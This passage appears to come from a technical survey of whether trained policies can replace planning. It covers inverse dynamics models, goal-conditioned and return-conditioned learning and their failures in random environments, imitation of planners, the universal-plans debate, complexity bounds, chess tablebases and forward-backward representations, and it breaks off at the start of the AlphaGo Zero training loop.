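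The alternative is to predict a distribution over actions. In the simplest version, the designer divides the steering angles into intervals and trains a network to assign a probability to each. The network learns to give about half the probability to 30 degrees left and half to 30 degrees right, and the agent samples one of the two. Diffusion models and flow matching, best known from image generation, can learn distributions over continuous actions with many dimensions. If the agent samples again at every step, the vehicle could still swing left and then right. The agent can prevent this by sampling a short sequence of actions and carrying out several of them before sampling again, as robot controllers often do. *ForceWAM* (2026), a system for tasks in which a robot presses on objects, uses a diffusion model over such sequences as its inverse model.

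*A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* (2026) compares these approaches on a robot with a flexible body. Three networks trained by regression did clearly worse than a flow-matching model that learned a distribution. The flow-matching model did best with an added penalty for actions that a learned forward model predicted would miss the wanted state. Its errors were then 5.0 mm on structured movements and 3.5 mm on random ones.

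### Predicting the next state first

An agent can also decide where to go next before deciding how to move. A *state predictor* predicts where the agent in the recordings would have been one or a few steps later, and an inverse model returns the action that leads there. Unlike a forward model, the state predictor does not take an action as input. It can supply the intermediate states that an inverse model needs but cannot find on its own.

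Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, worked out when this detour pays off. They compared it with *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by regression to copy the recorded action in each state. If both methods are as accurate as their inputs allow and the future state s′ is known, the detour lowers the expected squared error by

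Δ = E[Var(E[a | s, s′])]

Δ is the part of the variation in the actions that the future state explains. In the obstacle example, the best single action has an error of 900. Knowing which side the vehicle will be on next determines the action and reduces the error to zero, so Δ is 900. If all recorded runs took the same action in each state, Δ would be zero, and predicting the future state first would not reduce the error.

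In practice the agent has to predict s′. Schäfer and colleagues show that, with large samples and otherwise comparable methods, predicting s′ and then inferring the action needs no more data than behavior cloning as long as the squared bias from the state predictor does not exceed Δ. The revised version of *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?* adds that prediction also contributes variance, which reduces the advantage further. A state predictor trained to minimize squared error would itself place the vehicle halfway between the two routes, inside the obstacle. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this in their two-dimensional tasks by looking up the most similar recorded state and returning the state that followed it.

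In four of these navigation tasks, cloning needed on average about three times as many human demonstrations as the inverse model to reach the same performance, and up to five times as many. In a commercial video game, the agent had to pass 11 milestones on a 36-second tour. Cloning reached 81% of them with 25 demonstrations, and the inverse model reached 87% with 15. The state predictor in the game replayed the states of one recorded demonstration, which was enough for a fixed route but would not be for a new goal.

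Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, explain why the inverse model needs little data. First, it is often a simpler function than the policy. In any maze, the difference between two successive positions reveals the move, wherever the exit is, while a policy has to store the correct turn for every position. Second, the action is less random once the next state is known. On an empty grid with the goal at the bottom right, an expert may go right or down at random and still take a shortest path. The expert's next move is therefore unpredictable from the current square alone, but the next square reveals which move was made.

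An inverse model trained on a few recordings with known actions can therefore label the actions in a much larger set of videos, and a policy can then train on those videos. Morin and colleagues tested this method on 16 simple video games. The method did far better than cloning the original recordings alone in nine games and made little or no difference in the rest. As the first explanation predicts, the advantage was larger in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms.

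An accurate inverse model is of little use if it is given the wrong intermediate states. Before GC-IDM, Nguyen and colleagues trained an inverse model on pairs of successive states, and it explained 99.3% of the variance in the actions. But the agent performed poorly when they took the intermediate states from a straight line between the current state and the goal in the compressed space. *ForceWAM* deals with smaller errors of this kind by randomly distorting or omitting the recorded future during training, because the inverse model will receive only a predicted future when the robot acts.

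### Good luck in the recordings

A policy that predicts a distribution over actions avoids averaging but reproduces the habits of the agent in the recordings. Relabelling trains it to match p(a | s, g), the probability that the recorded agent took action a in state s, given that the run reached goal g. Writing the probability of "action a and goal g" in two ways gives

p(a | s, g) · p(g | s) = p(g | s, a) · p(a | s)

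Dividing by p(g | s), which is the same for every action, gives

p(a | s, g) ∝ p(a | s) · p(g | s, a)

An agent that wants to reach the goal should consider only the chance that an action leads there. The learned policy multiplies that chance by the share of the recordings in which the agent took the action.

Suppose the arm can shove the cup or carry it. A shove puts the cup on the mark half the time and otherwise slides it into a tray. Carrying always succeeds. The arm shoved in 90 of 100 recorded runs and carried in 10. The cup ended on the mark in 45 of the shoves and all 10 of the carries, so 45 of the 55 successful runs are shoves. The learned policy therefore shoves 82% of the time and succeeds 59% of the time (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 1), although it could succeed every time by carrying. If the agent always takes the most probable action instead of sampling one, it always shoves and succeeds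 only half the time. A million recordings in the same proportions would produce the same results.

A simple correction is to divide out the first factor, p(a | s). The ratio p(a | s, g)/p(a | s) is 0.82/0.90, or about 0.9, for the shove and 0.18/0.10, or about 1.8, for carrying, so choosing the action with the higher ratio gives the right answer. GLAMOR scores action sequences with ratios of this kind, using one network to estimate the numerator and another to estimate the denominator. The ratio is unreliable for actions that are rare in the recordings, because both numbers are then small and estimated from few examples.

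The correction also requires care when a sequence has several steps. In the earlier cup-and-post example, a recorded agent that looked where the push sent the cup would succeed every time, but an agent that replayed one of its sequences without looking would fail half the time. Paster and colleagues therefore collected GLAMOR's training data by having the agent follow plans fixed in advance.

In tests on 21 tasks with goals given as images, GLAMOR did at least as well as GCSL and another method on 17. After 500,000 training steps, for instance, it reached 97% of the goals in a task with a pole on a moving cart, compared with 9% for GCSL. It did worse on a few others, such as the game Montezuma's Revenge, with 13% against 30%. Unlike GCSL, GLAMOR also searches over sampled sequences at each decision, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the correction.

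### What repeated retraining does

After each round of training, GCSL and upside-down reinforcement learning run the new policy, relabel the new runs and train again. In the example, this solves the problem as long as the mark is the only goal. Each round halves the odds of a shove, because shoving succeeds half as often as carrying. The odds fall from 9 to 1 in the original recordings to 4.5 to 1 after the first round, then 2.25 to 1, and so on towards zero.

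Now suppose that the user sometimes wants the cup in the tray. Only a shove can put it there, so the agent always shoves when the tray is the goal. Half of these shoves end on the mark by accident, and relabelling turns them into examples of how to reach the mark. Let q be the share of runs in which the tray is the goal, and x the probability of a shove when the mark is the goal. The share of shoves in the fresh data is then p = q + (1 − q)x, and the next policy shoves towards the mark with probability

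x′ = 0.5p / (0.5p + 1 − p)

The table shows how often the agent succeeds when the mark is the goal.

| Round of training | Mark is the only goal | Tray is the goal in 10% of runs | Tray is the goal in 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 74% | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 89% | 82% | 57% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 94% | 55% |
| Limit | 100% | 94% | 50% |

When the two goals are equally common, each round of retraining makes the policy worse. Even a policy that always carried the cup to the mark would get worse, because its next training set would include shoves that happened to leave the cup there. Paster and colleagues prove in the GLAMOR paper that one-step GCSL cannot converge to the best policy whenever the best action for one goal sometimes reaches a second goal by chance and a different action would reach the second goal more reliably.

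*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) derives the same kind of recursion for tasks of any length. The old policy enters the recursion only as an average over all goals. The retrained policy can therefore reliably choose the right action for each goal only if the chance of reaching that goal differs sharply between actions, and randomness reduces this difference. In the paper's example, there are two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. An agent that starts with the best policy chooses the right action only 60% of the time after one round of retraining. Its success rate drops from 60% to 52% and stays there, even with more data or more rounds.

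### When conditioned policies are reliable

In a deterministic world, an action sequence that reached a goal once will reach it again from the same state, so no relabelled run succeeded by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that in worlds with chance events, a policy trained on relabelled runs with unlimited data reliably reaches a goal if and only if knowing that a run reached it does not change the probabilities of what follows each action. The shove violates this condition because it puts the cup on the mark half the time across all recordings, but every time in the runs that reached the mark.

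Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group helps predict the agent's actions but not the chance events. It then labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own return, and trains a return-conditioned policy on these labels. In the example, the groups would be shoves, with an average return of 0.5, and carries, with an average of 1, so asking for a return of 1 would produce a carry.

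Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with CQL, which learns a value function, on three tasks involving chance. The first is a gambling problem where one action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but loses money on average. The other two are Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average score in each task is 1.

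| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Most standard tests for learning from recordings, such as simulated walking and Atari games, are nearly deterministic, so they hide the errors an inverse policy can make when chance affects outcomes, as it does in driving and conversation.

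How much randomness a return-conditioned policy can tolerate depends on the recordings. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that, with unlimited data, the average return falls short of the requested return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the chance that a step does not turn out in the usual way, α is the share of recorded runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the length of a run. Because the bound divides by α, even rare surprises can cause a large shortfall if successful runs are also rare. Suppose a good action wins 99% of the time and a bad one wins 1% of the time, but the recorded agent took the good action in only 1% of its runs. Wins from the two actions are then equally common in the data, so the learned policy takes each action half the time. It wins 50%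 of its attempts, although always taking the good action would win 99%. If a win is a return of 1 and the policy is asked to win, its average return falls short of the request by 0.5, and the bound allows at most 0.525.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the learned policies and their success rates change continuously as a deterministic world becomes slightly random, so a little randomness changes them only a little. The 1% example doesn't contradict this, because there the good action becomes rarer in the recordings at the same rate as the surprises do.

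Return-conditioned policies can fail even in a world without randomness, because the agent may never have recorded a good enough run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, one action earns 1 point per step, but the recorded agent takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse place, one action earns half a point, and the agent takes it half the time. A moderate total is then more likely to have come from the worse place, so asking for one makes the policy go there. Only a request for more than H/2 points, where H is the number of steps, would send it to the better place. With 20 steps, fewer than one run in ten billion achieves any given total that high. The number of recordings the agent needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, like the count in the previous section.

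They observed the same effect with neural networks. A simulated point had to move to a target region in the centre of a plane, and the recordings came from a random walk that drifted to one corner. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the target, almost every recorded run that reached the target had lost more in the ring than it gained at the target, and the return-conditioned policies did not earn a positive score. When the reward instead increased gradually towards the target, the policies did well, because even poor runs contained information about the right direction.

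Asking for a higher return than the recordings contain does not help either. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance follows the requested return up to about the best recorded return and then drops sharply.

### Imitating a planner

If recordings of good behaviour are scarce, a planner can produce them. The designer runs a search on many states before deployment, stores the action it selects in each, and trains a policy to return the same action. This avoids the problem of luck as long as the planner rates actions by their average result over many rollouts. It also reduces averaging, because a deterministic planner always goes around the obstacle on the same side from the same position. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced their human demonstrations with runs of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, their combination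 of state predictor and inverse model reached 90% performance with a fifth as many demonstrations.

The policy also reproduces the planner's errors. If the planner compares only fixed action sequences, it undervalues gathering information before acting, and so will a policy trained on its choices. *Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) makes this point about controllers that decide whether to take a measurement, which is worth taking only if later actions can respond to the result.

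More generally, a policy never copies its planner perfectly. If it makes a noticeable error in 1% of its steps, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is 26%. After an error, the policy may be in a state that the planner never visited, where it has no training data to guide it and is likely to make more errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss for return-conditioned policies. The bound grows with the square of the run length and is proportional to a constant C. For every state, C must be at least as large as the ratio of how often the ideal conditioned policy visits that state to how often the state occurs in the data. If the data lack a state that the policy needs to pass through, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

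A planner's consistency makes it a good teacher, but it also makes this problem worse, because the planner's runs cover only a narrow range of states. The standard remedy, known since 2011 as DAgger, is to let the student act, record the states it reaches, run the planner from those states, and add the actions it chooses to the training data. Labeling these states would be tedious for a human teacher, but a planner can do it for any state it can simulate. Game-playing programs like AlphaZero similarly train on the results of searches run from positions in their own games.

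Huh's method applies this idea with a much smaller search. It first trains a basic policy through a learned forward model, then improves it backwards from the last time step:

1. Take a sample of states that the basic policy reaches in simulation, with small disturbances added.
2. In each state, simulate many rollouts in which all later actions come from the policies already improved for those steps.
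3. Calculate from these rollouts how a small change to the current action would affect the total cost, and adjust the action accordingly.
4. Keep the change only if it lowers the average cost in a separate set of rollouts.
5. Fit a function to the resulting pairs of states and actions, and use it as the policy for this step.

The search covers only the current action because stored policies choose the later ones. Those policies respond to simulated observations, so the method accounts for the benefit of observing. In a task with a controllable thruster, the improved policy's total penalty was 2.5% to 3.2% lower than the basic policy's and within about half a percent of the best tested planner's. The improved policy took 5 to 6 microseconds per decision. Huh also trained student policies to imitate a planner that accounts for later observations. Preparing such a student took about nine times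 as long for a simulated arm and sixty times as long for a docking task, but its performance was often similar.

Step 4 checks the adjusted actions but not the function fitted to them in step 5. For a state outside the sample, the function may return an action that no rollout has tested. Huh therefore limits how far the function can depart from the basic policy and evaluates the finished policy on new runs.

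### Joining pieces of separate runs

Suppose some recordings show the arm moving a cup from a shelf to the middle of the table in 12 steps, and others show it moving a cup from the middle to the mark in 15 steps. Together they show every movement needed to bring a cup from the shelf to the mark. But relabelling only pairs states from the same run, so the training data contain no example with the cup on the shelf and the mark as the goal. A neural network may still return a suitable action if the situation resembles others in the data, but the loss does not ensure this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned policies can fail to combine runs like these even with unlimited data.

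A value function can join the runs because it learns from single steps. The recordings that start in the middle of the table give a distance of 15 steps to the mark. Applying Kaelbling's equation for DG backward along the other recordings, one step at a time, gives a distance of 27 steps from the shelf to the mark, although no run covered the whole distance.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on value functions did far better than decision transformers and similar policies when trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through a maze, where a good route usually has to combine parts of several runs. But when the task was to turn a pen with a simulated hand, and the data were only 25 good human demonstrations, the decision transformer beat both value-based methods, one of which was highly unstable. The value-based methods recovered when given 5,000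 demonstrations from an expert policy.

A forward model also learns from single steps, so search can simulate the first half of one run followed by the second half of another. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) uses a learned forward model to generate these joined runs, that a return-conditioned policy can learn from.

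## Does learning remove the cost of planning or only move it?

Kearns and colleagues proved a lower bound for planners using a binary tree with one rewarded leaf. The bound also holds for learners, because it doesn't depend on whether an algorithm calls the simulator before or after the agent starts work. In a tree of depth 30, a million training attempts have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the leaf. Even a learner that never tries the same leaf twice needs more than 500 million attempts on average.

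Learning is harder without a simulator, because a simulator can start from any state the algorithm chooses, while an agent in the world has to return to the root and take 30 actions for every leaf it tests. A well-chosen network does not remove the difficulty either. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves lower bounds for methods that learn values, models or policies. A representation that fits the right answer well is not enough unless its accuracy passes certain thresholds.

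What a learner gains is memory. A planner that starts afresh at every decision would search the whole tree again on its next visit, while a learner can store the 30 actions that led to the reward. How much this helps depends on what changes between visits:

- If the reward stays at the same leaf, the learner pays for the search once.
- If the reward moves at random and nothing announces its new place, the stored route is useless.
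- If the agent is told the new leaf, and the leaf's name spells out the route to it ("left, right, right, …"), an inverse policy only has to copy the next word. The learner can pick up this rule from a few relabelled runs.

The last case does not contradict the lower bound, because the name of the goal contains information that the simulator does not provide. If the names were arbitrary, the learner would have to visit every leaf and store about a billion routes. Learning may therefore not be worthwhile, either because the agent reuses the result too rarely or because the result is too large to store.

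### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, c_search the cost of one decision by search, and c_policy the cost of one decision by the trained policy. Over N decisions, search costs N × c_search and the policy costs T + N × c_policy. The policy is cheaper once

N > T / (c_search − c_policy)

In the robot arm example, each search takes 15,000 calls to the forward model. Suppose evaluating the policy takes as much computation as one call, so each decision saves 14,999 calls. The designer runs the search in 100,000 states and trains the policy to imitate its choices. The searches take 1.5 billion calls, and fitting the policy might add the equivalent of 30 million. The policy then saves as much computation as its training used after about 102,000 decisions, or a little under three hours at ten decisions per second.

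The break-even point is close to the number of states that the planner labelled, because each label takes about one search and each decision by the policy saves about one. If a search took a thousand times as much compute, the training compute and the saving per decision would both grow about a thousandfold, and the break-even point would stay almost the same. A longer horizon delays it only if the policy also needs more examples. However, the compute needed before the first decision does grow with the compute per search, and may be more than anyone can supply.

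The rule assumes both methods choose equally good actions, so it leaves out the amortisation gap. It also counts only the decisions made before the policy goes out of date. A new gripper may require retraining, which restarts the count. Finally, the rule gives all computation equal weight, whether it happens during training or when choosing an action. A robot arm with a tenth of a second to choose an action may need a trained policy long before that policy has saved any computation overall.

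### The dispute over universal plans

Long before researchers trained large networks to store an agent's decisions, they argued about whether this could be done. A classical plan is a sequence of actions from one starting state to a goal. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that receives only the goal and works out a reaction for every situation it anticipates. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered around and knocked them down. After each disturbance, a robot with a universal plan looks at the blocks and carries out the stored reaction without replanning.

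Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, subtitled "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea", replied with a counting argument. Suppose that a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act or wait, it has two options in each situation, which makes

2^(2ⁿ)

possible universal plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. Thirty sensors give about a billion situations, and the number of plans has more than 300 million digits.

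Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store such a plan. A gate with two inputs and one output can be of 16 types, and each input can come from any of the n sensors or g gates. With one more connection for the final output, the number of different circuits with g gates is at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

Each circuit computes only one plan, so covering every plan takes at least as many circuits as there are plans. For 30 sensors, this requires circuits of about 20 million gates. With exactly 20 million gates, the circuits cover fewer than one plan in 2^23,000,000. Ten more sensors raise the requirement to about 15 billion gates. Ginsberg gives the growth as 2ⁿ for n sensors, but the formula yields 2ⁿ divided by somewhat less than 2n, which is still exponential.

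Thirty sensors are no longer a practical problem, because a table with a billion yes-or-no entries fits in 134 megabytes. But a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image amounts to 10,000 sensors, and no conceivable memory could hold an entry for every such image.

Ginsberg's counting argument applies to typical plans, but useful plans are not typical. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same count would show that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of the pixels also needs an exponentially large circuit. Ginsberg himself had seen that the count would rule out planning too, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to work out what to do, and that programs may be able to do the same because the world is predictable. Chapman noted that this predictability also helps a stored plan.

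Chapman backed his reply with a program. Ginsberg had offered the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which can stand in about 10⁵⁶ configurations. A circuit of 152 gates controls a simulated visual system that keeps a few markers on the scene:

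1. Mark the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find a block with the same letter.
3. Move anything on top of that block to the table.
4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block and return to step 2, or stop if there is no block above.

The circuit is small because it uses very little of its input. It doesn't have to identify the blocks on top of the required one, since they all go to the table.

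Blockhead differs somewhat from the universal plans that Ginsberg attacked. Its markers serve as a memory, so the same scene can lead to different actions. Its visual system also finds the blocks, and Chapman gave that system direct access to the program's record of where they were. Most importantly, stacking blocks on a table with plenty of room never requires the program to compare different futures. Chapman accepted that many other tasks require people to plan.

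In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers described his method as trading space for time, since the robot stores reactions for whole classes of situations and on average selects its responses faster. Ginsberg, on the other side of the debate, disagreed less than the papers' titles suggest. He had never denied that an agent could prepare for likely situations, and he thought approximate plans were reasonable for walking or playing a video game. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that give an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations. An inverse policy trained on a planner's choices stores the results of earlier planning and also returns an action in every situation.

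### Small plans and fast plans

Counting shows that most plans are large, but the plans that solve a particular kind of problem could still be small. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, studied a standard formalism in which a state is a list of true or false facts and each action changes some of them. They proved that if a universal plan reaches the goal whenever it can be reached, its size and running time cannot in general both be *polynomial*, that is, grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption.

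The proof encodes a 3-SAT puzzle in the starting state. In 3-SAT, the task is to set n yes-or-no variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the required value. For each n, Jonsson and colleagues construct a single planning problem whose actions set the variables and mark the satisfied clauses. The starting state determines which clauses the agent has to satisfy. One universal plan would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables, using at most 8n³ + 2n actions for each. If that plan were both small and fast, it would give a small, fast solution to all these puzzles, and the hierarchy would collapse.

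The task is trivial if the policy is allowed to be either large or slow. A decision tree that checks one fact after another gives its answer quickly but may have exponentially many branches. A program that searches for a shortest plan at every step and returns the plan's first action is short but may take exponentially long. Kearns and colleagues noted that their own planner, together with the simulator, is a compact description of a near-optimal policy. So a compact simulator always provides a compact policy, as long as the agent can wait for the answer.

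The planner has to look for shortest plans, because otherwise the agent may never reach its goal. Suppose a robot has to open a door and can also switch a lamp on or off. When the lamp is off, its planner returns "switch it on, then open the door", and when the lamp is on, it returns "switch it off, then open the door". Both plans work, but a robot that carries out only the first action and then plans again will switch the lamp on and off forever. A policy trained on the planner's first actions would do the same, even if it copied them perfectly.

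In some problems, an agent can also replace planning with extra actions in the world. If it can undo each action with another, it will eventually get to any reachable goal by acting at random. This random policy is small and quick to evaluate, but Jonsson and colleagues show that the number of actions it takes can grow exponentially with the number of facts in the problem.

### Problems without a compact good policy

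Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) showed in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that allowing a policy to fail sometimes does not always help. They studied problems whose state has many components, where each component of the next state depends on only a few components of the current one. Such a problem has a short description even though the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components.

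They constructed one problem of this kind for each size n. For any polynomial limit on the size of a policy's circuit and any polynomial factor, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit within the limit comes within that factor of the best expected reward. The result assumes that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. This is a standard conjecture, and a weaker assumption than that such circuits cannot solve puzzles like 3-SAT.

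The construction relies on a game from complexity theory. Arthur, who has limited computing power and a coin to flip, questions Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and tries to convince him that a statement is true. Some strategy for Merlin always succeeds if the statement is true, but every strategy almost always fails if it is false. In the planning problem, the state is Arthur's memory, the agent gives Merlin's answers, and the only reward comes when Arthur is convinced. Simulating Arthur is easy. But if a small circuit could play Merlin well, one could run it against Arthur to find out which statements are true without unlimited computing power.

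In these problems, no amount of training can do all the planning in advance, because a good policy is too large to write down. This differs from 3-colouring, the puzzle of colouring a network with three colours so that no connected points match, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to write down. Allender and colleagues add that every policy of polynomial size does very badly in a substantial share of the states. The theorem does not establish how common such problems are outside complexity theory, and a robot that moves cups does not need to solve one.

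### Is the model simpler than the policy?

These results raise the question of whether an agent should store a forward model, a policy or a value function. A simple model can have a complicated value function because values depend on what happens over many steps. For example, doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part gives a graph with two straight lines. Doing this 30 times in a row gives one with 2³⁰ lines, about a billion. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem of this type that Dong and colleagues published in 2020. The state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the model has a fixed number of linear pieces, but the action values under the best policy need exponentially many.

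Zhu and colleagues measured complexity by the size of circuits with a fixed depth. In their simplest example, the state is a row of n bits, an action flips any two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all bits are 0. A small, shallow circuit can compute the effect of an action. The value of a state is positive only if the number of 1s is even, since flipping two bits never changes whether that number is even or odd. Shallow circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to tell even from odd. Yet the best policy is simple. The agent flips any two 1s and does nothing once all bits are 0, which it can do without knowing whether it can reach the reward.

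Ordinary neural networks are more powerful than these circuits. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a network with few layers can represent the value function in the broader class of problems for which Zhu and colleagues proved their main theorem. They therefore built problems that are hard for such networks too:

| Problem | Forward model | Best policy | Value function |
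|---|---|---|---|
| Give up on a 3-SAT puzzle for a reward of 0.5, or try to solve it for a reward of 1 | Simple | Hard | Hard |
| Work out a circuit's output gate by gate, for a reward if the output is 1 | Simple | Simple | Hard |

"Simple" means that a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the function, and "hard" means that, under standard conjectures, no such network can. In the first problem, the right first action depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. In the second, the agent can always evaluate a gate whose inputs it already knows, but the value of the starting state is the output of the whole circuit.

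Both groups also trained networks of fixed size to fit these functions for simulated robots. In all four environments that Feng and Zhong tested, the errors were largest for the value function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the model and the reward. Zhu and colleagues had also found larger errors for the value function than for the model in five environments. But nobody knows the exact best policy or value function for these robots, so the experiments relied on agents trained by standard algorithms. The errors may partly reflect peculiarities of those agents.

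Some problems have policies that are simpler than their models. Pressing the button is the best way to call a lift, and this policy is much simpler than a model of the motor, the cables and the other passengers. The theorems prove that other problems have simple models and complicated policies, but they do not establish which kind a designer is likely to meet.

### Chess endgame tablebases

Chess endings show what it takes to store perfect decisions in practice. An endgame tablebase records the outcome under perfect play of every position with up to a given number of pieces, including kings. A program builds it backwards by listing all checkmates, then the positions from which a player can force one of them in a single move, and so on until it finds no new wins. The widely used Syzygy tablebases have covered all positions with up to seven pieces since 2018.

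| Pieces | Distinct positions | Approximate size of the Syzygy files |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | Under 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18 terabytes |

Each additional piece multiplies the storage by more than a hundred. There are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, so at the same rate those files would take up around two petabytes. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so Shannon's dictionary of correct moves is still far too large to store.

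The seven-piece files use only about a third of a bit per position, because neighbouring positions often have the same outcome and compress well. Ginsberg had doubted that chess has such regularity, since moving one piece by a square can change the best move. The regularity makes the table considerably smaller, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of pieces. Networks that play without search are far smaller than any complete table could be, but they make mistakes.

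The files store outcomes and distances instead of moves. To choose a move, a program tries each legal one, looks up the resulting position and takes the best. This search of depth one with an exact value function replaces extremely deep searches. In one seven-piece ending, for example, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. The tables also illustrate the break-even rule, because the computation had to be done only once and people all over the world use its results.

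### One representation for every reward

A tablebase serves a single goal, and an inverse policy only the kinds of goal that its designer foresaw. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, tried to store near-optimal policies for every possible reward in one learned object. Their *forward-backward representation* rests on the fact that the total reward depends only on where the agent goes and how much it earns there. Let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected number of times that an agent will take action a′ in state s′ after starting with action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the first action is then

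Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions, and r is the reward. M depends on the policy but not on the reward, so an agent can learn about it before anyone has chosen a task.

Touati and Ollivier train two networks, F and B, each of which returns a list of d numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written F · B, should give M. A further list z of d numbers selects one policy from a whole family:

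1. During training, pick z at random and adjust F and B so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) matches M for the policy that z selects.
2. When a reward is given, compute z = Σ r(s′, a′) · B(s′, a′).
3. In each state s, take the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

With this z, F(s, a, z) · z equals the sum for Q above. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal. The agent does not simulate anything when it acts. The designer can send the arm to the mark by setting z to the value of B there, and keep it away from a vase by subtracting a multiple of the value of B at the vase.

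An exact solution exists if d is larger than the number of states times the number of actions, which is 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves. With smaller d, the representation is approximate. If its average error is at most ε, measured relative to how often each pair occurs in the training data, the policy loses at most

3ε · max|r| / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, F · B has to match a quantity that averages 100. An error of 0.1 is only 0.1% of that average, but the bound allows a loss of up to 30% of the largest possible total reward. The training data also have to cover the relevant states, and the method does not specify how to collect that data.

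Ginsberg's counting argument shows why d matters. Every policy is the best one for some reward, such as a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action. A representation that serves all rewards exactly must therefore be able to produce every policy. A list of 100 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^3,200 values. A world with four actions and 1,601 states has more policies than that, so the list can't represent them all.

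With a small d, some rewards must therefore share a policy. Touati and Ollivier expect the method to preserve rewards that vary gradually over long distances and to blur local detail, and they observed this blurring in experiments. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they found that about 100 numbers were enough for the agent to navigate from the game's images. They trained B only on the character's position, so a user can reward the agent for being in any part of the maze, but not for what the ghosts are doing.

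## What do game-playing programs lose without search?

Board games give the cleanest measure of what search adds to a learned policy. The rules are an exact forward model, so bad moves cannot come from errors in the model, and a program can play thousands of games with or without search. Unlike an inverse policy, a game-playing policy does not need a goal as input, because the goal is always to win, but it replaces search in the same way.

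### Elo ratings

Researchers usually express playing strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, 200 points to 76%, 400 points to 91% and 800 points to 99%.

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of opponents. A program rated 2,300 in a tournament against other programs may have a very different rating in online games against people. Elo also assumes that a player who usually beats B will usually beat everyone B beats. Elo ratings are useless in rock-paper-scissors because that assumption fails.

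### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had started by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and knew only the rules. A single neural network takes a position s and returns a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move. Training goes as follows:

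1. Give the network random parameters.
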